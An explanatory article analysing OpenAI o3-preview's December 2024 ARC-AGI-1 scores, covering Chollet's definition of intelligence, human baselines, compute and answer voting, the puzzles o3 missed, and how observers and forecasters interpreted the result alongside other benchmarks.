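# OpenAI o3's December 2024 ARC-AGI Score and What It Should Have Changed

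## The ARC puzzles and what a pass was expected to show, 2019 to November 2024

On 20 December 2024, an unreleased version of OpenAI's language model o3 solved 75.7% of a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% when it could use far more computing power. Language models had done badly on this test for four years. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, called the result "a genuine breakthrough" in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), but said that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with something like the breadth of a human mind. People disagreed about what the score meant. Critics pointed out that the runs cost a great deal and that OpenAI had trained this model, later named o3-preview, on some of the published puzzles. Both complaints reflected an older uncertainty, since nobody had established what a high score on these puzzles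 would predict about anything else.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which was renamed ARC-AGI in 2024. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) criticized AI researchers for judging their systems by skill at particular tasks, such as chess. We can infer general ability from a person's skill at chess because nobody is born knowing the game and the player had to learn it with a general-purpose mind. We can't infer the same about a machine, because its developers can produce as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the game or supplying unlimited practice, and the finished program may be useless at everything else.

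Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks. The measure must account for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had, and how far the test departs from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

The formal definition separates the learning system from the "skill program" it produces for a given task. In chess, the training algorithm is the learning system and the trained player is the skill program. In ARC, the learning system takes a few examples and produces a rule, which is the skill program. A test of intelligence should grade the learning system on tasks that neither it nor its developers anticipated.

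Chollet offered this as a useful definition and said that others might be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical objection, that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude at those puzzles.

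A test that compares people and machines fairly should assume only knowledge that both can have. Chollet took his list of such knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology which holds that humans start life with a few basic assumptions. They expect the world to contain solid, lasting objects and agents that pursue goals, and they have a sense of small numbers and of simple geometry, such as inside and outside. Children have all of this by about the age of four. ARC puzzles require no language or facts about the world.

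### A small puzzle, worked

The small puzzle below has the same form as a real ARC puzzle but is much easier. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the black background.

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
0 3 0      0 0 0     5 0 0      0 0 0     4 0 0
0 0 0  ->  0 0 0     0 0 2  ->  0 0 0     0 0 0  ->  ?
0 0 0      0 3 0     0 0 0      5 0 2     6 0 1
```

The examples suggest that coloured cells fall to the bottom of the grid. In the test grid the 6 and the 1 are already at the bottom, but the 4 has a 6 below it, and neither example covers that case. Someone who thinks of the cells as solid objects will have the 4 land on top of the 6, making the middle row 4 0 0 and the bottom row 6 0 1. A solver who suspects that the 4 might replace the 6 can use the second attempt to try that.

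ARC grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, with ten colours, and a puzzle typically comes with three examples (format restated in Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The solver has to build the whole output grid, including choosing its size, and get every cell right. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts, but the later competitions allow two. Every puzzle has its own rule, so in principle memorising one puzzle's rule doesn't help with the next.

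Chollet conceded in 2019 that the 1,000 puzzles might overlap in their concepts and might be solvable by shortcuts that involve no intelligence. Grading also checks only the final grid, not the rule that produced it. Two later studies, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) and *PotARCin* (2026), examine whether a model that gives the right answer has grasped the intended rule.

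### Puzzle sets, the 85% line and human scores

By late 2024 the collection had four parts. The public training set has 400 easier puzzles that teach the format and basic concepts, and the public evaluation set has 400 harder ones. The organisers keep a private evaluation set of 100 puzzles for scoring competition entries on machines without internet access. In 2024 they added a semi-private set of 100 more unpublished puzzles for testing commercial models, and the headline o3 scores come from this set. Commercial models run on their owners' servers, so some of these puzzles may have leaked to the companies.

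The organisers meant all three evaluation sets to be equally hard but found that they were not. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, from mid-2024, reported that the program that had won the 2020 competition scored 39% on the public evaluation set and 17% on the semi-private one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% and 14%. ARC Prize could not tell how much of the gap came from easier public puzzles and how much from models having seen the public answers online. Scores on a set of only 100 puzzles are also noisy, with a standard error of five percentage points at a true success rate of 50%.

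The competition, also called ARC Prize, began in June 2024. Chollet ran it with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, and the prize pool exceeded $1 million. To win the grand prize, a program had to score 85% on the private set, running offline and finishing within 12 hours, which shut out closed commercial models. The organisers opened a public leaderboard for those models, with internet access allowed and the cost of a run capped at $10,000. The cap followed from Chollet's definition. ARC Prize noted that a program with unlimited computing could solve the puzzles by trying every combination of simple operations, so its score would no longer reflect efficiency.

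Knoop described the 85% pass mark as the lower bound of the human average. Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), that average people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had scored about 85%. The organisers' publicity, quoted in Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2024), said that humans "easily" score 85%. But Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) that this baseline came from the training puzzles, which are clearly easier than the ones that count towards a pass.

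A larger online study, *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024), confirmed this a few months later. It tested 1,729 people on all 800 public puzzles, and they averaged 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the public evaluation set. Two people who tried the private puzzles for the organisers scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one. A score of 75% is therefore above the online participants' average on the public evaluation set but well below the scores of two capable testers. The average participant would probably score below 64.2% on the private puzzles, which appear to be harder. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-1 could mean anything from the mid-sixties to the high nineties, and 85% was a round figure within that range.

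### Scores before o3

In the early years, the best results came from programs written specifically for ARC. The first competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force, trying chains of hand-written operations until one turned every example input into its output. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o, a far larger investment, scoring 5% in 2024.

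Test-time training raised scores during 2024. Before answering a puzzle, the contestant's program briefly retrains its neural network on that puzzle's examples, so the network is no longer frozen when it is given a new puzzle. Chollet told Patel that the leading system of early 2024 would score only 1 or 2% without this step; with it, and with practice on millions of generated puzzles, the system reached about 35%. The eventual competition winner used the same technique to reach 53.5%. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the year's top score was 55.5%, from a team that was ineligible for the prize because it kept its method private.

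Reasoning models arrived in September 2024 with a preview of OpenAI's o1. Ordinary language models start answering at once, but developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps first, rewarding them when the chain ends in a correct answer. On an ARC puzzle, the model might propose a rule, test it against the examples, find a mismatch and try another. The computing used to produce an answer, rather than to train the model, is called test-time compute. A developer can increase it by letting the model write longer chains or by running many separate attempts and choosing among the results.

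Models can use very different amounts of reasoning on the same puzzle. Chollet and colleagues later cited an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, while Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. ARC Prize also noted that in OpenAI's results for o1 on a mathematics exam, exponential increases in computing produced only linear gains in accuracy.

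AI Stats' *o1*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists an ARC-AGI-1 score of 31% for the December 2024 release of o1 at its medium setting. The highest setting scored about 32%. That was six times the score of GPT-4o, a model only months older.

| System | Score | Puzzle set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 0% | public | Patel |
| 2020 competition winner | about 20% | private | *ARC-AGI-3* |
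| GPT-4o, 2024 | 5% | semi-private | ARC Prize |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | 14% | semi-private | ARC Prize |
| o1, medium setting, December 2024 | 31% | semi-private | AI Stats |
| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's method, 2024 | 43% | semi-private | ARC Prize |
| 2024 competition winner | 53.5% | private | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| Many 2024 entries combined | 81% | private | ARC Prize |

On the day of the o3 result, ARC Prize also disclosed that a large ensemble of competition entries could score 81%, although no single entry had passed 56%. The entries must have solved different puzzles, which suggests that most of the private set could be solved by one specialised method or another. The prize threshold was 85%, four points higher, so reaching it would not on its own show that a system was a general problem-solver rather than a large enough collection of narrow methods.

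Chollet and colleagues reported in December 2024 that the 2020 entries, taken together, had already solved 49% of the private puzzles, almost entirely by brute-force search. About half of the test could therefore be solved by methods that few people would call intelligent.

I would not push the 81% too far, though.

ARC Prize did not explain in its post how the entries were combined. If a puzzle counted as solved whenever any entry solved it, the ensemble's answer was in effect picked after the correct one was known. The 2024 entries also included networks that were retrained on each puzzle as they attempted it, which is closer to the adaptation Chollet wanted to measure than blind search is.

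### What people said a pass would mean

These views can be compared using a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a system can pick up unfamiliar skills of many kinds. If such a system would pass ARC 90% of the time and a narrower one 30% of the time, the ratio is 3, and a pass raises the 20% to about 43%. If narrower systems would pass 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5, and a pass raises it to only about 27%. The 81% ensemble is evidence that narrower systems would pass more often, which lowers the ratio.

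In 2019, Chollet thought a human-level ARC solver would let people program a computer by showing it a handful of examples, for a range of tasks nearly as wide as that of human thought. He also called these claims "highly speculative" and compared them to the 1973 hope that progress in chess would carry over to broad cognitive abilities. Nobody had yet checked whether ARC scores predicted performance on other tasks.

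The language around the 2024 competition was bolder. ARC Prize warned on its website that research was being pulled "toward a dead end", and the organisers' launch note, *ARC Prize* (2024), said that a solution would at most unlock "the tech tree towards AGI". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disliked the new name, as she wrote in *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* (2024).

In the June 2024 interview, Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year. Patel pressed Chollet on whether one that did would put us on track for AGI. "Quite possibly, yes," Chollet answered, provided its developers had not tried to anticipate the test in training. A model trained on millions of generated ARC-like puzzles could score highly just because some of them overlapped with the test, and Chollet counted that as memorisation. Chollet accepted some fine-tuning to convey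 core knowledge, as well as letting the model write and run code. Even a solution that met these conditions would, in Chollet's view, probably not be AGI in itself, though it would be a huge milestone.

The two also disagreed about how hard the next step would be. Patel reported that researchers optimistic about language models already accepted that scale alone would not be enough. They expected to add deliberate reasoning through test-time compute and reinforcement learning, and thought this would be fairly straightforward work over the next couple of years. Chollet called it "the very hard and unobvious part", and Knoop expected ARC to take years to solve. If a reasoning model passed ARC soon afterwards, that would count against Chollet's estimate of the difficulty, but not against the claim that bigger models of the old kind would fail.

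Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, started work on ARC with GPT-4o a few days before Patel recorded the interview. He gave the model each puzzle as an image and as text, along with worked examples of careful reasoning, and had it write about 5,000 short Python programs that might implement the rule. He then picked the 12 most promising programs, showed the model their output, and collected about 3,000 attempted repairs. For his final answers, he used the most common outputs from programs that reproduced all of the puzzle's examples. After six days of work, this method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles, with three attempts at each. A smaller version scored 43% on the semi-private set. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, and Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70% would take about two million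 programs per puzzle.

Greenblatt took the result as evidence against Chollet's view that language models only retrieve memorised solutions. Choosing among a few thousand programs works only if one of them is likely to be right, so the model must have learned something from the examples while reading them. He acknowledged that it learned far less well than a person does.

He gave three top engineers with a year, $10 million of computing and permission to fine-tune GPT-4o a 70% chance of beating typical Mechanical Turk workers on the public evaluation set for under $100 a puzzle, and a 35% chance of reaching 85%. For his own method on a next-generation model with much better vision, he put the chances of those two results at 60% and 30%. OpenAI's later test met neither set of conditions, so it cannot show whether these forecasts were right, but they show that a well-informed observer thought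 a pass quite possible with methods already known.

Greenblatt also expected a pass to be weak evidence of progress towards AI that could transform the economy or speed up research. He thought intensive effort could raise ARC scores a great deal without improving performance on realistic work, and he preferred tests of whether AI can do the job of a research engineer. A pass that is likely under many different hypotheses does little to distinguish between them. Chollet, by contrast, thought a pass was unlikely but would be very informative under the right conditions. Greenblatt did consider expensive results useful as an early warning, because a system that can do a task today at ten times the cost of human labour will probably do it for much less within a few years.

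There were few public forecasts, and few people contributed to them. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) opened on the forecasting site in July 2024 and drew only four forecasters. Their median was July 2026, and the middle half of the distribution ran from June 2025 to March 2028. Metaculus resolved the question to 20 December 2024, before that range began. A second question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), had 19 forecasters and an estimate of June 2026, though the estimate itself is undated.

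*Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, shows an undated 49% chance that a program would reach 85% on the private set by the end of 2025. Greenblatt ran a separate Manifold market, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, with a cost limit of roughly $10,000. Its end-of-2024 option resolved to "no" because o3-preview's cheaper run scored 83% and the run that passed 85% exceeded the limit. One trader regretted "trading too fast before reading the fine print".

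## The test of o3 on 20 December 2024

OpenAI closed 2024 with twelve daily announcements. It invited ARC Prize to take part, according to the organisation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). On the last day, ARC Prize presented o3-preview's scores on a livestream with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Mark Chen, its senior vice president of research.

ARC Prize tested o3 on the 100 semi-private puzzles and the 400 public evaluation puzzles. OpenAI set the amount of computing, with 6 samples per puzzle in one run and 1,024 in another. A sample is one complete attempt, from reading the puzzle to writing a finished grid.

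The model received the grids only as text, in rows of digits with one digit per cell. An OpenAI employee who did not work on the o-series models gave the opinion, in the blog post *Beating ARC the hard way*, that most people could not solve the puzzles in that form. The newsletter post *o3, Oh My* reproduces the main instruction, one sentence asking for the rule that links the input grids to the output grids. In the same post, Brandon McKinzie of OpenAI said that the team had simply written down a format that looked clean and used it. Greenblatt, by contrast, had given GPT-4o long worked examples of careful reasoning.

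| Run | Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, low-compute | 100 | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| Semi-private, high-compute | 100 | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
| Public, low-compute | 400 | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | not given |
| Public, high-compute | 400 | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | not given |

The semi-private scores are not whole numbers because some puzzles have more than one test grid, as Melanie Mitchell explained in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, written the day after the announcement.

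Chance can shift a score on 100 puzzles by several percentage points. If a model's true success rate is p, the standard error of its score on n puzzles is √(p(1−p)/n), which is 4.3 percentage points for the low-compute score and 3.3 for the high-compute one. The ranges within two standard errors are about 67% to 84% for low compute and 81% to 94% for high compute. The competition's 85% pass mark lies inside the high-compute range, so a score of 87.5% doesn't establish that o3-preview would reliably clear it. Mitchell thought 100 puzzles were too few for strong conclusions.

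Chance cannot account for the jump over earlier models, though. *OpenAI's o3* (2024), an article in the newsletter Interconnects, reproduces Mike Knoop's list of scores, with o1-preview at 21% and o1 pro, a version of o1 that uses more computing per question, at about 50%. Even o3's low-compute run scored about 26 points higher than o1 pro, a gap roughly four times the combined standard error.

The public scores are higher than the semi-private ones, by 7 points in the low-compute runs and 4 in the high-compute runs. Gaps of that size could easily arise by chance, and they are much smaller than the 2020 competition winner's gap of 22 points. If o3-preview had relied heavily on public answers it had seen online, the gaps would probably have been wider.

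### What the extra computing bought

On the semi-private set, the low-compute run produced 600 samples and the high-compute run produced 102,400. Dividing the token totals by those numbers gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both cases, so the high-compute run made more attempts at each puzzle rather than longer ones.

The attempts must have run largely in parallel, because 170 times as many tokens took only about eleven times as long. The reported times are hard to interpret. Even if all six samples ran at once, each would have had to produce 56,000 tokens in 1.3 minutes, or more than 700 tokens a second. The 1.3 minutes may be an average over puzzles that the model worked on simultaneously.

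ARC Prize put the computing used with 1,024 samples at 172 times that used with six. The semi-private score rose by 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points for each of roughly seven and a half doublings. The share of puzzles that the model missed fell from 24.3% to 12.5% on the semi-private set and from 17.2% to 8.5% on the public set, so the extra samples removed about half of the failures in both cases. The gain on the public set is nearly four times its standard error, which indicates that the extra samples did help.

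In the public runs, by contrast, the average sample length fell from about 46,000 tokens at low compute to 23,000 at high compute. Easier puzzles may explain why the low-compute average is below 56,000, since ARC Prize later found that the released o3 tended to spend more tokens on puzzles it got wrong. But both public runs used the same 400 puzzles, so difficulty can't explain why the average halved at high compute. Perhaps the high-compute run stopped short of 1,024 samples on some puzzles, or perhaps the two token counts include different things. ARC Prize's report does not explain the difference, so the finding that the extra computing produced only more attempts rests on the semi-private runs.

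### Choosing an answer from 1,024 attempts

The rules allow two answers per puzzle, and OpenAI did not describe how these were selected from the samples. Mitchell understood the method to be a vote, in which the model attempts the puzzle many times independently and the most common grid becomes the answer. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, interpreted it the same way in the Interconnects article. He thought the six-sample run was similar to o1 pro, which the research firm SemiAnalysis had said takes the most common of several parallel responses. It is also unknown how a vote would have supplied the second answer, though the second most common grid would be an obvious choice.

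Voting helps because wrong attempts often differ from one another. Suppose the model finds the right grid in 30% of its attempts and never makes the same mistake twice. With six samples, the right grid has only a 58% chance of appearing at least twice and winning outright. With 1,024 samples, it appears about 300 times and is practically certain to win. But if the model makes one particular mistake more often than it finds the right grid, extra samples make that mistake more likely to win the vote, and the model fails the puzzle unless its second answer is correct.

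If this was the method, the high-compute run was not brute force in the usual sense. Someone trying every combination of a lock needs to be right only once, because the right combination opens it. o3-preview had no such signal to show which of its 1,024 grids was right, and even a correct grid would have lost the vote if it turned up only once or twice. Mitchell first called the method "brute-force compute" but later decided the term was a poor one, since a trained network generates each attempt intelligently. She preferred "heuristic search", meaning a search that uses what the network has learned to guess where to look.

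Participants in *o3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, were less sure that OpenAI had only used a vote. The opening post argued that OpenAI must have done more, because it was unclear how voting could use so much computing. One commenter later accepted that it might have been only a vote, but still thought the method involved a good deal of brute force. On a puzzle the model missed with six samples and solved with 1,024, any single attempt probably had a low chance of success.

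That is a fair inference about those puzzles, but they were only about an eighth of the semi-private set. ARC Prize published no results for sample counts between 6 and 1,024, so 50 or 100 samples might have done nearly as well. Another commenter pointed out that the low-compute run, with only six attempts, far outscored o1. If Lambert was right about o1 pro, that model also used voting and still reached only about 50%, so most of the improvement must have come from better individual attempts.

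### Chollet's hypothesis and OpenAI's account

Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's report on the test, offered an explanation of how o3 worked, which he labelled speculation. In his view, an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs absorbed from human writing, and it retrieves and applies one of them in response to a prompt. This works for familiar tasks but fails on ARC, where each puzzle requires a combination of ideas that the model has not stored. To solve such puzzles, a system has to assemble a new program while answering.

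Chollet suggested that o3-preview did this by searching through possible chains of thought, each of which serves as a program written in ordinary language. He compared the process to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's system for playing board games, which searches a tree of possible moves and uses a neural network to choose which branches to explore further. In o3-preview, a second model would presumably evaluate partly written chains of thought so that the system could continue the promising ones and back out of the others. Exploring so many chains would explain why one puzzle could use tens of millions of tokens.

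He also saw two weaknesses in such a system. Because its programs would be written in English rather than code, a computer couldn't run them and check their output against the examples. Another model would have to judge them, and its judgment may fail on unfamiliar material. The system would also depend on chains of thought that people had written and labelled, unlike AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself.

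OpenAI's staff described something simpler. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese wrote in a thread quoted in *o3, Oh My* that o1 was '"just" a LLM trained with reinforcement learning' and that o3 came from scaling up that training, which rewards a model when its chain of reasoning ends in a correct answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* likened this to the training of AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor. Both accounts draw on the same family of game-playing systems, but Chollet's concerns how they search during a game, while OpenAI's concerns how they learn beforehand.

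Lambert sided with OpenAI, finding no evidence "other than hearsay" that it had added a tree search. His Interconnects article showed why people had been drawn to the idea. At o1's prices, the reported cost per puzzle implied about 80 million tokens for one answer, far more than a single chain of thought could hold. But spread over 1,024 samples, this comes to about 78,000 tokens each, or nearer 55,000 based on the actual token counts, which one model can write in a single pass.

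The tens of millions of tokens that Chollet attributed to exploring a tree come from 1,024 samples of 56,000 tokens each. This removes the main reason for supposing that a search was needed. Chollet could still be right, since a search could take place within each sample.

The two accounts may also be closer than the argument suggested. According to *Beating ARC the hard way*, o3 would propose a solution, test it within its own reasoning and try again until one worked, and it sometimes considered giving up and guessing. That is a search in the everyday sense, and Chollet was right that the model was constructing something new for each puzzle. But one model could do all of this in one continuous text, with no separate judge. OpenAI has not published enough about o3-preview to settle the matter. In practice, a developer could extend the simpler system with more of the same training, without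 inventing better search machinery.

### The puzzles it missed

With 1,024 samples, o3-preview solved 366 of the 400 public puzzles and missed 34. ARC Prize published the model's attempts and asked outsiders to study the missed puzzles, because many of them were straightforward for people. In one example that ARC Prize displayed, the solver has to draw lines between pairs of blue squares, and every rectangle that a line crosses has to turn blue.

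Within days of the test, Mikel Bober-Irizar, an AI researcher who had worked on ARC before, published *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*. He sorted the public puzzles by the total number of cells in their example grids and found that language models, which had long been good at the smallest puzzles, succeeded less often as the grids grew. Models before o3 struggled once the examples contained more than about 512 cells, while the limit for o3-preview was perhaps 4,096.

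To check whether larger puzzles also have harder rules, Bober-Irizar looked at the results of H-ARC, a study of online participants. People found some puzzles much harder than others, but their success rates did not depend on grid size. Compared with the average participant, o3-preview did better on small puzzles and worse on the largest.

The text format is a likely reason. A person sees a coloured square as one object, but a language model receives it as digits spread along a single line of text, where two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart. The model then has to write out the answer, which can run to 1,800 tokens, without losing its place. Bober-Irizar thought that in several of the failures o3-preview clearly had the right idea but produced a grid of the wrong size or left out a row. In earlier work with GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA, he had also found that letting the models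 read the grids column by column as well as row by row could as much as double their scores, although he expected a smaller benefit for reasoning models.

He then tested the explanation directly by doubling every row and column of the puzzles, so that each cell became a block of four. The picture looks the same to a person, and the rule is nearly unchanged. He had no access to o3-preview, and o1 was too expensive, so he used o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. It had solved 39 of the original puzzles on the first try but solved only 8 of the enlarged versions.

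The drop from 39 to 8 somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the experiment started with puzzles that the model had just solved, and some of those successes were lucky. Bober-Irizar had begun with 57 puzzles that ARC Prize's team had recorded as solved by o1-mini, and in his retest the model solved 39 of them again, or 68%. At that rate, it would have solved about 27 of the 39 on another try at their normal size, which is still far more than 8.

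### Whether the score measures abstraction

Grid size complicates any comparison between o3-preview and its predecessors. Most of the public puzzles cluster around 1,024 cells, which lies between the old models' limit and the new one's. Suppose two models are equally good at finding rules and solve 90% of the puzzles whose grids they can keep track of. If one can keep track of the grids in a quarter of the puzzles and the other in 95%, they will score about 23% and 86%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest improvement in handling large grids could look like a sudden arrival of abstract reasoning. Bober-Irizar concluded that ARC-AGI-1 may have understated earlier models' reasoning and overstated o3's advance.

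Better handling of grids probably explains only part of the real jump, though how much is uncertain. Keeping track of many related details over a long text is useful for much more than coloured grids, and Bober-Irizar acknowledged that a truly general system ought to cope with larger puzzles. OpenAI also announced large gains that day on mathematics and programming tests, which contain no grids.

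Later work on other models supports the point that these puzzles test more than reasoning. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied models that receive puzzles as images. They had a model describe each image separately in words, so that the description could not give away the rule, and then gave the descriptions to a model to help it solve the puzzle. Scores rose substantially. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of the failures to misread images. That figure cannot be applied to o3-preview's 34 failures, because the three datasets did not include ARC-AGI-1 itself and o3-preview read digits rather than images.

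A correct grid can also be misleading if the model reached it by a rule that happens to fit the examples. Mitchell raised this possibility the day after the announcement and recalled a neural network that had learned to play the video game Breakout. It scored very highly, but its play collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. The network had apparently learned what to do for particular arrangements of pixels, without a general idea of a paddle or a ball.

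Mitchell and seven colleagues later looked for shortcuts of this kind in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", and asked the released o3 and two other models to state the rule along with the answer. The stated rule nearly always matched the model's grid, so it was a reasonable guide to how the model had solved the puzzle. The released o3 got 77% of the grids right from text on its medium setting, slightly more than the 73% people got from pictures. But about 28% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 8% for people.

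The models received the puzzles as numbers, and some of their unintended rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours. In one puzzle the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. That rule fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels and the rule failed on the test grid. In another puzzle the answer is the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 chose the second smallest of the least common numbers, which happened to give the correct answer.

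The score therefore understated o3-preview's ability to abstract when the model had the right idea but dropped a row, and overstated it when the model reached a correct grid through a coincidence in the numbers. The 28% figure comes from a different model and an easier set of puzzles, so it cannot be used to correct the 87.5%. Measuring the net effect of these errors for o3-preview would require testing it on new versions of puzzles it had already solved, with the same idea in a different size, arrangement or setting. Mitchell asked for tests of this kind in December 2024, but OpenAI released a different model the following April.

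## How observers read the score, December 2024 to February 2025

When OpenAI announced o3, almost nobody outside the company could use it, so people had to judge it from a livestream, ARC Prize's report and a few other benchmark scores. Some decided that AGI had arrived, while others doubted that the puzzles measured general intelligence. The people who set priorities for AI safety work mostly based their conclusions on something other than the ARC score.

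### Chollet's two statements

Chollet wrote for ARC Prize that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." He thought o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen, and that no amount of extra computing would have let GPT-4 do the same. He also advised readers to plan for such abilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

Chollet took the result as proof that "architecture is everything" and that further progress would depend on new ideas. This was the weakest part of his argument, because OpenAI's staff described o3 as o1 with more reinforcement learning. If that was right, OpenAI already had the new idea and could make further progress with more of the same training. Jason Wei of OpenAI drew that conclusion in a comment quoted in *o3, Oh My*, pointing out that o3 came three months after o1, whereas the older approach had produced a new model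 every one to two years.

In the same report, Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 did not amount to achieving AGI and that he didn't think o3 was AGI yet, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also cited an early trial of ARC-AGI-2, the harder version then in preparation, which suggested that o3 might score under 30% even with high compute. He expected a smart person to score over 95% on the new version without training.

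He also said we would know AGI had arrived when nobody could create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. o3 clearly fell short of that, since the puzzles it missed and the draft of ARC-AGI-2 were both made up of such tasks.

Chollet's two statements are consistent because he compared o3 with earlier language models when he called it a breakthrough, and with people when he denied that it was AGI. A model can improve enormously on its predecessors and still fail at things most people find easy. He also did not raise his standard after seeing the score, since he had told Patel in June that a system that passed would probably not be AGI in itself.

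No developer can train for his criterion, because it has no fixed set of questions. But it depends on how good people are at inventing tests, and it can be too strict for some purposes. Suppose a system could do most paid work but still lost its place in very large grids. Test writers could keep producing large grids, so the system would not count as AGI even though it was already transforming the economy. Someone worried about AI's effects on jobs or security can't hold off until a system meets the criterion.

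The 30% estimate was also tentative. Chollet wrote of "early data points" and did not say how many puzzles the trial had used. Some readers still treated the estimate as an established result. One, quoted in *o3, Oh My*, argued that since o3 "scores 30%" on ARC-AGI-2, its reasoning clearly had not improved and its gains came only from training on ARC puzzles. Even if the figure was right, showing that o3's reasoning had not improved would require an earlier model's score on the same puzzles.

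Readers often quoted one of Chollet's statements without the other. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about language models, posted the passage about updating all intuitions on its own. In a longer post the same day, he also quoted ARC Prize's statement that o3 was not AGI. The next day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo* that many fans had quoted Chollet's praise but almost none seemed to have read further.

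The press also made some mistakes. In the Nature news article *How should we test AI for human-level intelligence?*, Nicola Jones (2025) quoted the words "a genuine breakthrough" and compared o3's 87.5% with a previous best of 55.5%. The 55.5% came from a competition that used a different set of puzzles and strictly limited computing, so the scores are not directly comparable. New Scientist's article *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning* included "still not AGI" in its headline, but wrongly reported that many low-compute entries had already scored above 81%. That score came from combining many entries.

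### The other scores announced that day

OpenAI presented o3's results on several other tests in the same livestream, and many people found these more important than the ARC-AGI score. Most of the figures below come from posts by OpenAI staff and others collected in *o3, Oh My*. The earlier SWE-bench record and the experts' score on GPQA Diamond come from the LessWrong post *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*.

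| Test | What it contains | o3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | programming contests | rating of 2,727 | 2,469 for the median gold medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics |
| SWE-bench | real problems in open-source software | 71.7% | 55%, the best score at the start of December |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 87.7% | 78% for o1, about 70% for human experts |
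| FrontierMath | unpublished, very hard mathematics problems | 25.2% | 2%, the best earlier score |

The Codeforces rating placed o3 about 175th among the site's human competitors. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* relied mainly on the science and programming results and treated ARC as one more test on which o3 was approaching human performance.

o3's score on FrontierMath surprised specialists the most. The research organisation Epoch AI had launched the benchmark six weeks earlier, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected its problems to "resist AIs for several years at least". Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI had forecast a score of 25% by the end of 2025, with an 80% range of 14% to 60%, and o3 reached 25% a year early.

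The score was harder to interpret than it looked because the problems vary widely in difficulty. About a quarter are at the level of the hardest student competitions, half require serious graduate-level knowledge, and the last quarter resemble research problems. A model could therefore score 25% by solving only the easiest group. Elliot Glazer, who led the test's development, said o3 had solved problems in all three groups.

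That did not explain how it had solved them. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quoted a comment that most solutions to the hardest problems relied on "heuristic shortcuts". The article suggested that a model with a huge store of mathematical facts, given a thousand tries, might stumble on a trick that made a problem easier than its writer intended. Besiroglu described the 25.2% as a first-attempt score, but a single submitted answer can draw on many samples, as o3-preview's ARC answers did.

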